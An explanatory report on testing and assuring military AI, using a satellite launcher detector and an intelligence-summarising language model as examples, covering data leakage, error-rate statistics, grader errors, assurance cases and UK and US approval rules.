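If a launcher stands in the same spot for a week and a satellite photographs it every day, the archive will hold seven nearly identical tiles. If the team then assigns each tile at random to training (80%) or testing (20%), any tile in the test set will almost certainly have a near-copy in the training set. The chance that it has none is about 1 in 16,000. The detector can then score well by recognising that corner of the field. Engineers call this leakage, because information from the test set has got into the training set.

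The Software Sustainability Institute advises people who build datasets to check for duplicates, but an exact-match search will miss two photographs of the same site taken a day apart. It is safer to put every image of a site on the same side of the split between training and test data. The British ministry advises teams that divide a single dataset to confirm that each part has the same characteristics as the whole. This check is useful, but it could make a leaky split look good, because near-copies in both parts help a split to pass, while a split by site may look uneven. Passing the check does not show that the test images contain anything new to the detector.

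Wrong labels can make the worse of two detectors score higher. If 50 of 1,000 test tiles labelled "launcher" really show fuel lorries because a trainee confused the two, a perfect detector flags 950 tiles and scores 95%. A second detector, trained on tiles labelled by the same trainee, also flags the fuel lorries and scores 100%. Reviewing the tiles on which detector and label disagree would reveal the wrong labels when testing the first detector, but not the second, because it agrees with every label. A second analyst therefore has to relabel a random sample of the test tiles without seeing the first label or the model's output.

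Relabelling does not help with launchers that no analyst can see. If people labelled the archive from the same images the detector is tested on, they will have marked a tile with a well-hidden launcher as empty, and the detector's miss will be scored as correct. To measure such misses, the team needs another source of information about where the launchers are. It could park its own vehicles under nets at recorded positions and photograph them from the satellite, or it could use reports from people on the ground.

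A detector may also learn a shortcut, which is a feature that often appears with launchers in the archive but isn't part of a launcher. If most of the launcher pictures show vehicles on concrete pads and most of the others show farmland, a detector that finds only concrete will do well, and it will do equally well on test tiles from the same archive. The assurer can check for this by testing the detector on empty pads and on launchers on grass, and reporting those scores separately. If it flags the empty pads, the 95% was partly a score for finding concrete. But the assurer has to think of the shortcut first, and a neural network may have picked up on a shadow or a camera artefact that no human would notice.

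Repeated use makes even a well-made test set less reliable. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the detector, each of which would find 90% of launchers in the long run, and tests them all on the same 200 launchers. Chance alone will make some look better than others. If their errors are unrelated, the best will typically score about 94%. The team picks that one and reports 94%, although it is no better than the rest. In practice, versions of one model tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect of chance, but developers may try hundreds of versions and adjust each based on the last score.

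The UK Ministry of Defence warns developers against tuning a design to its training and test data. Verification data are the main protection against this, but only while the developers have not learned from them. If the verification team rejects the detector and hands over the 30 tiles that the detector got wrong, the developers can fix its errors on those 30, and the next score on the same set will overstate the new version's performance. The directive does not limit how often a team may reuse verification data. A careful team would describe the weakness to the developers, for example "misses launchers in long shadows", keep the tiles to itself and collect some new ones for the next round.

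#### Language models that have seen the questions

Leakage can also affect large language models, because their training text, much of it from the public web, may include published test questions and answers. Suppose a headquarters tests a model's ability to summarise intelligence using declassified reports whose official summaries have been online for years. The model may reproduce an official summary from its training data. If it does, its score would be weak evidence of how well it would summarise a new report.

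A ministry can compare the training and test sets of its own detector tile by tile, but it usually cannot see the text a commercial language model was trained on. The British directive requires teams to document the provenance of all training and test data, which is difficult for a commercial model. The British ministry acknowledges that components bought on the open market are harder to assure, and it requires suppliers who build on them to give compelling arguments for continued confidence in the result.

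The headquarters can get better evidence by writing its own test. Analysts could take reports written after the model's training ended and write new summaries for comparison. They could also change the names, dates and numbers in an old report. If the model's summary still contains the original details, the model probably memorised them. The new test also needs protection, because a supplier that keeps the questions may train the next version on them. In the 2025 edition of its guidebook, the Department of Defense left testing of generative AI largely to later editions, so testers who followed it had to work out much of this themselves.

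### Synthetic images

Foreign missile launchers are harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians are, so developers often add synthetic data, which are made by people or software rather than collected from the world. A team might paste a computer-drawn launcher into a real satellite picture, or add haze to a real photograph.

The detector may learn to recognise how the team makes its synthetic pictures. Thales' *Why Defence AI needs synthetic data you can measure, not just generate* mentions over-sharp edges, visible tiling and unnatural uniformity as flaws that some methods produce. If every pasted launcher has an unusually crisp outline, the detector may learn to look for crisp outlines. It will then score well on synthetic test tiles and badly on real ones. A white paper by Thales and the AI company Faculty argues that "looks realistic" is a poor reason to trust such data, according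 to ADS's *Thales and Faculty evaluate synthetic data assurance for Defence AI* (2026). Both firms sell AI to defence customers and stand to gain from a market in assurance, but the argument is sound. As the UK Ministry of Defence says in its own directive, AI can respond to different features of the data from those a human would use, so the data should not be checked by eye.

The Department of Defense suggests some better ways to check whether synthetic images resemble real ones. Testers can apply principal components analysis, a method that finds the main ways in which a set of data varies, to the real and synthetic images separately. Very different results suggest that something is wrong with the synthetic set. Testers can also watch for a gap between the model's performance on real and synthetic images during training, and examine which features influence the model most in each case.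 These checks do not prove that the two kinds of image are alike in every respect that matters, because nobody knows beforehand which features the model will use.

It is safest to train on synthetic images and keep real ones for verification, even if there are only a few dozen. Testing on so few images gives a less precise result, but it measures performance on real launchers. If a condition appears only in synthetic images, such as a new enemy vehicle that no satellite has yet photographed, the team can still run the test and report its score separately.

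### Preparing for a war that has not happened

All these rules assume that someone can collect test data resembling what the model will process in use, which may be impossible in war. Launcher crews who learn that satellites are finding them will try nets, decoys and hiding in woods, and keep using whatever works. Unlike changes in the weather, these changes are aimed at the detector's weaknesses. Even a flawless sample of peacetime images could therefore greatly overstate how well the detector would perform in war. *White paper* (2026), on the transfer of civilian research to defence, similarly argues that real operations and enemy action can differ from field tests and undermine a case for trusting a system if that case rests on testing alone.

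Data from a current war reduce the problem somewhat, because they show what soldiers do to avoid being seen. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, under a deal that will let it train military AI on battlefield data. But such data come from one war, with its own terrain and weapons, and a future enemy can study the same war and change its habits.

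A more convincing reply is that the team can state where its evidence stops and test what the detector does there, without predicting the wartime score. The UK Ministry of Defence requires the team to demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs from outside the domain, including departures that enemy action might reasonably cause. It also asks teams to consider whether the system should "fail safe" or "fail operational". A detector that fails safe might mark a snowy province as "not assessed" on the commander's map, which is much better than leaving it blank and implying that nothing was found. One that fails operational might continue to flag tiles in snow, with a warning that its miss rate is unknown.

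The Department of Defense wants to know whether performance falls gradually or suddenly at the edge of the tested conditions. Suppose the detector finds 95% of launchers at 20 degrees from vertical, 94% at 25 and 60% at 30. Detection then drops sharply just beyond the table's limit of 25 degrees, and the team would be wise to lower that limit. The team could also test camouflage by giving some engineers a week and a small budget to hide real launchers from the detector. If a cheap net cuts detection from 95% to 10%, the commander learns of the weakness before the enemy exploits it, although the team cannot use the trial to predict how many launchers the enemy will cover.

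Stating a detector's limits helps most when someone can tell that it has crossed one. Snow is obvious, and the date and angle are on record. But the only sign of a new kind of net may be a fall in the number of flags, which could equally mean that the launchers have left. The commander can't rely on the detector's stated confidence either, because Simpson's program was highly confident when it was mostly wrong. Monitoring after release may eventually reveal the change, but perhaps not before a convoy has set out. More peacetime testing will not make the detector suitable for a commander who needs to know that a road is clear. The British directive forbids teams from adopting AI where the difficulty of assurance leaves too much risk.

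## How test results support a claim about error rates

After testing a detector on suitable images, a team still has to turn the results into a claim that a commander can use, such as "this detector finds at least 95% of launchers". The figure may not measure what the commander needs to know, or the test may have been too small to support the claim.

### Why most flags can be wrong

On an average day, the launcher detector flags 9.5 of the 10 launchers in its 10,000 tiles and misses 0.5. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 empty tiles, producing 99.9 false alarms.

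| Measure | Question it answers | Formula | Launcher detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | What share of launchers does it flag? | True flags ÷ all launchers | 9.5 ÷ 10 = 95% |
| False-alarm rate | What share of empty tiles does it flag? | False flags ÷ all empty tiles | 99.9 ÷ 9,990 = 1% |
| Precision | What share of its flags are right? | True flags ÷ all flags | 9.5 ÷ 109.4 = 8.7% |

A supplier could truthfully say that this detector "catches 95%" of launchers, even though more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. There are 999 empty tiles for every launcher, so wrongly flagging just 1% of the empty tiles produces about ten false flags per launcher.

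Precision therefore depends on the base rate, which is the share of tiles that contain a launcher. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate:

precision = s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The same detector's precision changes with how common launchers are, so a precision figure means little without the base rate. If launchers become ten times more common, the detector makes 95 true flags and 99 false ones a day, and its precision rises to 49%. If they instead become ten times rarer, its precision falls below 1%. On a test set in which half the tiles contain launchers, it would be 99%.

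In its guidebook for testers, the Department of Defense calls sensitivity "recall". Engineers often combine recall and precision into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which can hide important differences between models. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 50% precision has the same F1 score, 0.66, as one with 50% sensitivity and 95% precision. If ten launchers appear each day, the first detector misses one every two days and the second misses five a day. The department warns that decision makers on most real missions would care which of two such models they used, and that using the wrong measure can do more harm than using none.

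### When a score of 80% means 80%

Many detectors also give each tile a score that users read as the chance that it contains a launcher. A model is well calibrated if P(launcher | score = s) = s for every score s, so that 80% of the tiles that score 80%, for example, contain a launcher. To check this, the team sorts the test tiles into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share of tiles that contain launchers. The Air Force program that reported 90% confidence but was right about a quarter of the time was very poorly calibrated.

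Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose that half the tiles in the training and test sets contain launchers, and that 80% of the test tiles given a score of 80% do contain one. For a tile with that score, the picture raises the odds of a launcher from even to 4 to 1, which multiplies them by four. In service, where one tile in 1,000 contains a launcher, the same picture raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 4 to 999, which is a chance of 0.4%. A team can correct the scores in this way if it knows the base rate, but in a war it may have to estimate that rate by guessing.

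A calibrated model can still be useless. If a model gave every tile a score of 0.1%, it would be perfectly calibrated on an average day, but an analyst could not use the scores to choose which tile to open.

### How many launchers a test needs

Suppose the detector finds every launcher in a test. A poor detector could have done the same by luck. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no miss in n trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The team can claim with confidence c that the miss rate is below p if this chance is no greater than 1 − c, which requires:

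n ≥ ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To show a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence, p is 0.05 and the formula gives 58.4, so the detector must find 59 launchers out of 59. To show a false-alarm rate below 1% with the same confidence, it must leave 299 empty tiles unflagged out of 299. At 95% confidence, the number of test cases needed is approximately 3 ÷ p. In the launcher test, 95% confidence means that a detector that misses 5% of launchers or more would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a detector that has passed is 95% likely to meet the sensitivity requirement.

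A detector that misses one of 59 launchers scores 98%, but this result supports a claim of only about 92% sensitivity at the same confidence. To support the 95% claim with one miss, the test needs 93 launchers.

The team has to choose the test size beforehand. If it plans for 59 launchers, sees one miss and then adds another 34, it has given the detector two chances to pass. A detector with a sensitivity of exactly 95% would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

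Larger tests are also fairer to good detectors. Each test below supports the claim of 95% sensitivity at 95% confidence.

| Misses allowed | Launchers needed | Chance that a detector with 99% sensitivity passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The smallest test rejects an excellent detector nearly half the time. A detector that finds exactly 95% of launchers will almost certainly fail all four tests, which are designed to reject detectors no better than that. A ministry that wants proof of a 95% detection rate therefore has to buy a detector whose true rate is higher.

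The 95% confidence level is only a convention. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to demonstrate performance targets with a confidence "commensurate with the risk associated with failure", but sets no number. If missing a launcher could lead to the loss of a ship, a team might reasonably ask for 99% confidence, which raises the minimum test size from 59 launchers to 90.

#### Fifty-nine pictures of three launchers

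The formula applies only to independent trials, and pictures of the same launcher are not independent. If the detector recognises a particular vehicle on a particular patch of gravel, it will probably recognise it in the next 20 pictures. In the extreme case, it either always finds a given launcher or always misses it, so 59 pictures of three launchers amount to only three trials. Three successes in three trials support a claim of only 37% sensitivity, because a detector that finds 37% of launchers would find all three about 5% of the time.

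The effective number of independent trials is usually between three and 59. A cautious team counts launchers or sites instead of pictures, and tests enough of them to support each claim it wants to make. To show a commander that the detector finds 95% of launchers in each of two provinces, the team needs to test it on at least 59 launchers in each.

### Setting a pass mark

A pass mark should reflect the consequences of each kind of error. Suppose that lowering the detector's threshold would raise its sensitivity from 95% to 99% and its false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%. Misses would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 a day, while false alarms would rise from about 100 to about 500. The detector would therefore raise about 1,000 extra false alarms for each extra launcher it found. If an analyst takes three minutes to dismiss each one, that is 50 hours of work. A commander whose airfield is within range may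 consider this worthwhile, but someone compiling a monthly survey probably would not.

If the losses from a false alarm (F) and a miss (M) are measured in the same unit, the detector should flag a tile when the chance that it contains a launcher is above F ÷ (F + M). If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.1%. This rule works only if the detector's scores are calibrated.

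Few people can say how many hours of an analyst's time a missed missile launcher is worth, so it is often easier to set a separate limit for each type of error. If the analysts have 20 hours a day, they can open 400 tiles, so the false-alarm rate cannot be higher than about 3.9%. The commander decides how many misses are tolerable. The detector passes if the test shows, with the chosen confidence, that a single threshold meets both limits. Where a false alarm could lead to a strike, the false-alarm limit has to be much stricter.

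The Department of Defense expects its testers to check that the balance between precision and recall, in both training and testing, matches the priorities of the forces that will use the system. Otherwise, developers may set that balance by default when they choose the formula that the training program optimises.

### "Globally at least equivalent"

A team can compare the model with the method it will replace instead of setting a new pass mark. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams that do this to consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. Matching an inadequate method would not meet the standard. If the targets are still acceptable, the Ministry's directive says it "may be appropriate" to use the principle of "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE) performance, under which the new method must do at least as well overall as the old one.

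Comparing the detector with the old method requires a measurement of the old method's performance, which may not exist. It also requires a large test. Suppose analysts and the detector both really find 80% of launchers, and the team wants to show with 95% confidence that the detector is no more than five percentage points worse. To have an 80% chance of showing this, the team needs about 800 launchers for each method, or somewhat fewer if both examine the same images and tend to miss the same launchers. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a set of slides introducing the American guidebook, calls comparative requirements "problematic" for AI that does human-like tasks.

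An average can also hide a loss. Suppose eight launchers a day are in a northern province and two in a southern one. These are the shares that three methods would find:

| Method | North | South | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts searching without the detector | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Analysts using the detector in both provinces | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| Detector in the north, unaided search in the south | 95% | 80% | 92% |

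Using the detector everywhere meets the standard if "globally" refers to the overall figure. But missed launchers in the south rise from 0.4 to 1.0 a day, which puts troops there in more danger. The directive's glossary spells out the abbreviation without defining it. Another passage lets a team argue that the AI's "specific risk" is no greater than that of the system it replaces, but does not specify whether this must hold in every region.

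The argument for accepting the detector is that it reduces the total number of missed launchers from 2.0 to 1.4 a day. This argument weakens if the enemy moves launchers to the south, and once more than a third of them have moved there, the detector does worse overall than the unaided analysts.

British safety engineers have also argued about applying GALE to roads. The Highways Agency used it for a pilot smart motorway scheme, in which traffic uses the hard shoulder. A contributor to the Safety-Critical Systems Club newsletter warned in 2010 that this could cause ethical difficulties, particularly if it meant abandoning the older duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. The launcher example shows why that duty matters. The detector already beats the analysts at 86%, so under GALE the team has no reason to look further. The older duty would lead the team to consider keeping the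 unaided search in the south, which raises the overall figure to 92% and leaves neither province worse off. The team should at least report results for each province, so that anyone who accepts a loss in one of them knows about it.

### Testing a model that writes summaries

A tile either contains a launcher or does not, but two good summaries of the same intelligence can differ in content, order and emphasis. A common solution is to have experts list what any good summary must include and must not do, and then to mark each summary pass or fail on each item. Air University points to standards in ICD 203, an American intelligence directive, that could supply some of the items, such as whether the reader can trace each statement to its source.

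*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test 20 language models on mission analysis, the stage of American military planning in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Each of ten fictional crises came with ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. Experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail items, and the best model, Muse Spark 1.3, passed 62% of them. Briefs from the main group of models included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that a planner would have to infer.

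At least 60% of the failures to make a required point were plain omissions, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners", which was true but too vague to use for planning.

The experts also listed harmful moves, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. A model can be good at avoiding these and still leave a lot out. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest harmful moves, about three per brief, but came fifth on coverage. The benchmark's weighted score adds nine points for a critically important finding and subtracts nine for a critically harmful move, so the finding can cancel out the harmful move. A headquarters would do better to set a separate limit on critically harmful moves.

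The planners who helped to validate the benchmark wrote no briefs themselves, because a human brief takes a team a week or more. Without a human score to compare with the 62%, the results cannot show that a model is "at least equivalent" to human staff. There is even less evidence about the decisions that follow. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, found no paper that measured whether AI support made decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated.

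#### Scores that reward looking complete

Checklists take a lot of work, so developers often measure how closely the model's text resembles one written by a person. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, tested this approach on situation reports about natural disasters, which resemble military ones in form. Two language models wrote reports from social media posts, and Kumar compared these with reports by humanitarian organisations. For the three disasters with the most data, reports that scored higher on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity, tended to cover fewer of the expected topics.

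Counting topics was misleading too. On one cyclone, the best set of AI reports covered the expected topics about as fully as the human reports did, according to the machine grader whose marks were closest to Kumar's own. But across the three main disasters, the AI reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. Most of those figures were not in the posts, so a better model could not have found them there. A team testing a summariser should check names, numbers and dates separately from topics, and check whether the source documents contained them.

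#### Outputs that vary

A language model can summarise the same documents differently each time, so the tester should run each set several times, but the extra runs do not count as independent trials. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues collected at least three briefs per crisis from each model and averaged them before comparing models. With only ten crises, their scores were uncertain by about ±0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. Models next to each other in the ranking scored too closely to tell apart, despite the 1,257 items.

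The distribution of failures also matters. Suppose two models each omit a vital warning from 20% of summaries. One does so at random, so three runs on the same documents would all omit it less than 1% of the time. The other always omits it for the same fifth of the document sets, so rerunning it does not help. Both models have the same average error rate, so that figure cannot be used to tell them apart.

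#### Graders who make mistakes

Human graders disagree even about pass/fail items. Four qualified planners marked the same 190 items for MA-Bench and split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A machine grader, GPT-5.6, agreed with the planners' majority on 78% of the remaining items, and it agreed with individual planners about as well as they agreed with one another. On critically harmful moves, it matched the majority only 64% of the time, partly because the scoring of these items was confusing. The counts of harmful moves are therefore less trustworthy than the counts of omissions.

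Machine graders are often better at ranking systems than at deciding whether one has reached a pass mark. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) compared automatic and mostly human grading of reports that AI systems wrote from news articles in several languages. The two methods ranked roughly four in five pairs of systems in the same order. But one system covered 50% of the expected facts according to the automatic grader and 23% according to the mostly human grading. With a pass mark of 40%, that system would pass under automatic grading and fail under mostly human grading.

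If the team knows how often the machine grader errs, it can correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978:

true share correct = (raw share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here, sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. In one example, a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time scores 60% with this grader, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The grader overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is.

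To estimate the grader's error rates, people have to mark a sample of the same kind of answers. Suppose they mark 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones and find the error rates in this example. If the grader then passes 70% of the answers in a very large test, the corrected figure is 67%, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Having people mark more answers will narrow that range, but running the grader on more answers will not. The correction also assumes that people have settled on a right mark for each answer, which is doubtful for items on which qualified planners split evenly.

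Some models may not yet be reliable enough to grade this kind of work. In a RAND study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked language models to sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness. In preliminary tests, the models were right 48% to 54% of the time. Models might do better on a simpler pass-or-fail task, but a headquarters would need to check that on its own documents.

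Grading errors also affect how many summaries a test needs. If graders caught every serious omission, finding none in summaries of 59 independent sets of documents would show, at 95% confidence, that the model makes such omissions in less than 5% of summaries. If graders catch only 80% of them, a model with a 5% omission rate will appear to have a rate of 4%, and the test needs 74 sets to support the same claim.

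## Testing stages, permission to use and monitoring

A detector that finds 177 of 181 launchers on its developers' computers has passed a demanding test, but it has not yet been tried on a headquarters' network or by a tired analyst, and it could fail in either case. Testers therefore start with the model alone and then test it in conditions close to those of real use. Someone must then decide whether to permit that use, and monitor whether the permission is still justified.

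### From the laboratory to a field exercise

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has four test frameworks, which cover the model, its integration with a larger system, its use by people, and operations. CDAO's slides *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describe this kind of guidance as a way to get working-level testers with no background in machine learning 80% to 90% of the way to a solution. The Department of Defense's guidebook of February 2025 covers developmental testing, which happens while engineers are still building the system. DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024) covers operational testing, in which typical users work with the whole system in realistic conditions.

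In model testing, the team runs the detector alone on images with known answers. This is the cheapest stage, and usually the only one with enough cases to measure error rates precisely. It can also show whether the training procedure is stable, since training twice on the same images may produce different detectors. If five training runs give sensitivities between 94% and 96%, the team can retrain later with some confidence, but a range of 80% to 96% means the good version was partly luck. Developers do much of this work. Under the DoD manual, they share one test set with government testers so that both measure the same thing, and the testers enlarge their own independent set over time.

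Integration testing puts the detector inside the larger system, with its image archive, network and map display. A small computer at a forward headquarters may not have room for the full model, so engineers might compress it by storing its numbers less precisely, which might reduce sensitivity from 95% to 91%. The computer may also be too slow. If it handles two tiles a second and 10,000 arrive at once, the last result comes 83 minutes later, when the launcher may have left. Model testing reveals neither fault because it uses the developers' hardware and has no time limit. Government test teams typically run integration testing with the programme office and the contractor. The programme manager must also give the operational testers the training data and the model's technical specifications.

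Testing with users shows what people do with the output. Suppose analysts learn that nine in ten flags are false and start to dismiss flags too quickly, including a quarter of the correct ones. The detector still flags 95% of launchers, but the analysts report only 71%. The DoD manual calls for testers to examine whether users can predict what the system will do and recognise when it is operating outside the conditions it was built for. The manual makes this part of operational testing, but the DoD wants developmental testers to examine it much earlier, because redesigning a finished system is expensive.

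In operational testing, a unit carries out representative missions against a realistic adversary. The service's operational test agency, not the developer, runs the exercise. An opposing team hides its vehicles and moves them after each satellite pass. The exercise might show that the detector finds launchers and analysts confirm them, but that the report takes two hours to reach anyone who can act on it. Separate tests of survivability must include deliberate attacks on the AI, such as corrupting its training data or altering a target's appearance to fool it.

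Field exercises are too small to replace model tests. If the opposing team has five launchers and the detector finds them all, the result shows only that sensitivity is at least 55%, at 95% confidence. Exercises are useful for revealing problems nobody had thought to measure. The stages also overlap in practice, and the Department of Defense wants testing to be continuous instead of a series of events.

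### Whether the American documents still apply

The CDAO website still listed all four frameworks in July 2026, and *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* treated the office's guidance as current in June 2026. The Department of Defense described its guidebook as an initial release and promised more. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024. It is unclear whether the department has amended it since, so a programme office should check before citing it in a contract.

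As issued, the manual covers the launcher detector but not a language model that summarises intelligence. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. Meanwhile, the department has moved ahead with such systems, launching Agent Network in June 2026. Its AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. An agent is a program that pursues a goal through several steps, choosing its own sources and tools. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, note that the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that these rely on assumptions, such as a stable system with known inputs, that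 hold less well for agents. Whether the department has enough testers even for simpler models is in dispute.

### Results, recommendations and permissions

People often say that a system "passed" when they mean a test result, a recommendation or a permission. "The detector found 177 of 181 launchers" is a test result. "The evidence supports using it to rank tiles in the two provinces, but not in snow" is a recommendation. "This headquarters may use version 3 for ranking tiles until 31 October" is a permission.

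Richard and colleagues similarly distinguish testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against criteria, and from the decision to field a system. Whoever makes that decision also weighs operational need, cost and schedule, and usually works outside the test organisation. A commander can therefore have good reasons to permit a detector that testers advised against, for instance if the only alternative is no search at all. This doesn't change the testers' finding, and the commander should not describe the detector as having passed. Nor does a good test result authorise use, since the tester may know nothing about the legal or political risks of using the system.

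It is not always clear whether a use has been permitted. If a general watches a demonstration and says "get this to my analysts by Friday", that is a request. It becomes a permission only if the general has the authority to approve that level of risk and has seen the evidence. If a headquarters has permission to use a language model for routine correspondence and an officer uses it to summarise three intelligence reports, the software is approved and the officer has access to it, but nobody has assessed the risk of that use. A useful permission therefore names the version, the task, the users, the conditions and an end date.

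### An assurance case for the launcher detector

An assurance case is a document that states a claim about a system, presents evidence and gives the argument that connects them. The argument is needed because test results alone do not explain why a system is fit for use. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a computer model of British airspace, adds two elements to the assurance case, the context that limits the claim and a strategy for dividing the claim into smaller ones. It also recommends stating assumptions explicitly so that outsiders can challenge them.

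The main claim for the launcher detector might be that, in daylight images of open ground in the two provinces from April to October, it is fit for choosing which tiles analysts open first. The team could support this with four smaller claims. All the figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| It flags at least 95% of launchers in each province | It found 177 of 181 launchers in each, all at different sites | The developers had never seen these images, which came from the satellites in service | Friendly crews parked the launchers, and enemy crews may hide theirs better |
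| Analysts can open every flagged tile | It raised at most 190 flags a day in a month's trial, and analysts can open 400 | The trial used every image from both satellites | An offensive would bring many more vehicles into the open |
| Images outside its limits appear on the map as "not assessed" | Software marked 299 out of 299 such images correctly | Each image carries a record of its sensor, angle and date | The record does not show camouflage |
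| The team will notice if it gets worse | Monitoring staff found nine of ten faults that testers planted | The faults resembled ones that other teams have reported | An enemy's new trick may resemble none of them |

The argument is easy to neglect because the evidence looks impressive without it. Suppose all 181 launchers in one province stood in the open in July. The evidence would still be true, but it would not support a claim about April to October, because shadows, crops and mud change over those months. A reviewer who checked only that the team had run the test and recorded the score would miss this problem. Richard and colleagues regard the missing argument as the main danger with agents, because test evidence can satisfy the required process without showing how the system will behave in service. They think a team can still defend narrow claims with declared gaps if the test methods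 are mature, but cannot defend a claim that the whole system is safe.

Two competent auditors may disagree about the same assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions with interested parties about using assurance cases for certification, in which one issue was the difficulty of finding objective criteria for accepting a case. The work also requires expertise in both safety and data science. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends evidence and arguments that testing was sufficient, including how much of the operational design domain the tests covered, but its directive doesn't set a standard for a sufficient argument. Cockburn and Farrow list the adequacy of evidence and argument among eight difficulties in applying the directive, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936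 directive*.

An assurance case is still better than a folder of test reports, because a commander who wants to send a convoy down an unflagged road can see that the main claim does not cover whether such a road is clear.

### Who may approve a British system

Before a British defence organisation uses AI, it has to give each use an ethical risk rating that combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. Ethical risk here includes physical harm, unfair treatment, unreliability and unclear responsibility. The rating determines who can approve the use.

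| Residual ethical risk | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, for example the committees that approve major requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The large budget-holding organisation that runs the project, which may delegate to ordinary business processes |

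A project can therefore reach ministers even if it costs too little to have come to their attention otherwise. For risks rated major or above, teams should also record why they chose AI over existing technology. The published directive does not define the five ratings and leaves the detailed method to separate guidance, so two teams could send similar detectors to approvers of quite different rank.

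The directive singles out AI that contributes to "kinetic effects", such as missile strikes, and novel or contentious uses. It requires teams to refer these to the ministry's AI policy unit "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". The wording suggests that this condition applies to kinetic uses as well as to other projects, so a targeting aid with a moderate rating may need no special referral.

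#### When the safeguards do not work

The rating measures residual risk, which the ministry defines as the severity of a risk if the safeguards "are in place and working as intended". Suppose the launcher detector supplies candidates for a target list. It raises about 100 false alarms a day. An analyst is supposed to reject 99% of them, and requiring a second source to confirm each launcher is supposed to stop 95% of the rest. If both safeguards work, a false launcher gets onto the list about once every 20 days.

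Now suppose the analyst rejects only 90%, and the second source stops only half of the rest because it is often another report based on the same image. Five false launchers a day then get onto the list, 100 times as many as planned. The team's rating would have hidden this possibility from the approver. The decision could also have gone to someone more junior, because a team that trusts its safeguards more gives a lower rating, and a lower rating means that someone of lower rank examines those safeguards.

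There are still good reasons to use residual risk. If ratings ignored safeguards, almost any tool connected with targeting would rate as severe, and the Second Permanent Secretary would have too little time to study each one. Teams would also have less reason to add safeguards. It would be better to keep the residual rating and also show the approver the risk without safeguards, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the rating if the most important one fails. If losing one safeguard would move the detector from moderate to severe, it would be sensible to send the decision to a more senior approver.

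A team may also count safeguards that are not yet in place, such as a training course for analysts that starts next March. The ministry distinguishes residual risk from target risk, the level an organisation aims to reach, so the course should not count towards residual risk yet. But a hurried team could read "if controls are in place" as permission to count it. An approver can prevent this by asking for the names of the analysts who have finished the course.

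#### The duty to halt

The ministry requires teams to halt deployment or development if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is happening or there is a catastrophic risk, and to resume only when they can manage the risk well enough. An operational system that behaves outside its acceptable bounds must also come out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. For the detector, this second rule depends on somebody having written the bounds down. The rule is easy to apply if the approval assumed a false-alarm rate of no more than 2% and the rate reaches 3%, but if the approval only described the detector as "accurate", its users can disagree about whether it is out of bounds.

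Halting the detector must also be safe. Once it is off, analysts who have relied on it for a year still have 10,000 tiles to search each day. Even at 30 seconds a tile, that would take 83 hours, so with 20 hours available they could search about a quarter of the tiles. The halt plan should therefore specify which quarter they search first, and the commander should know beforehand how much of the province would go unsearched. Otherwise people will be reluctant to switch off a detector even when they know it is faulty.

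### Checking a model in service

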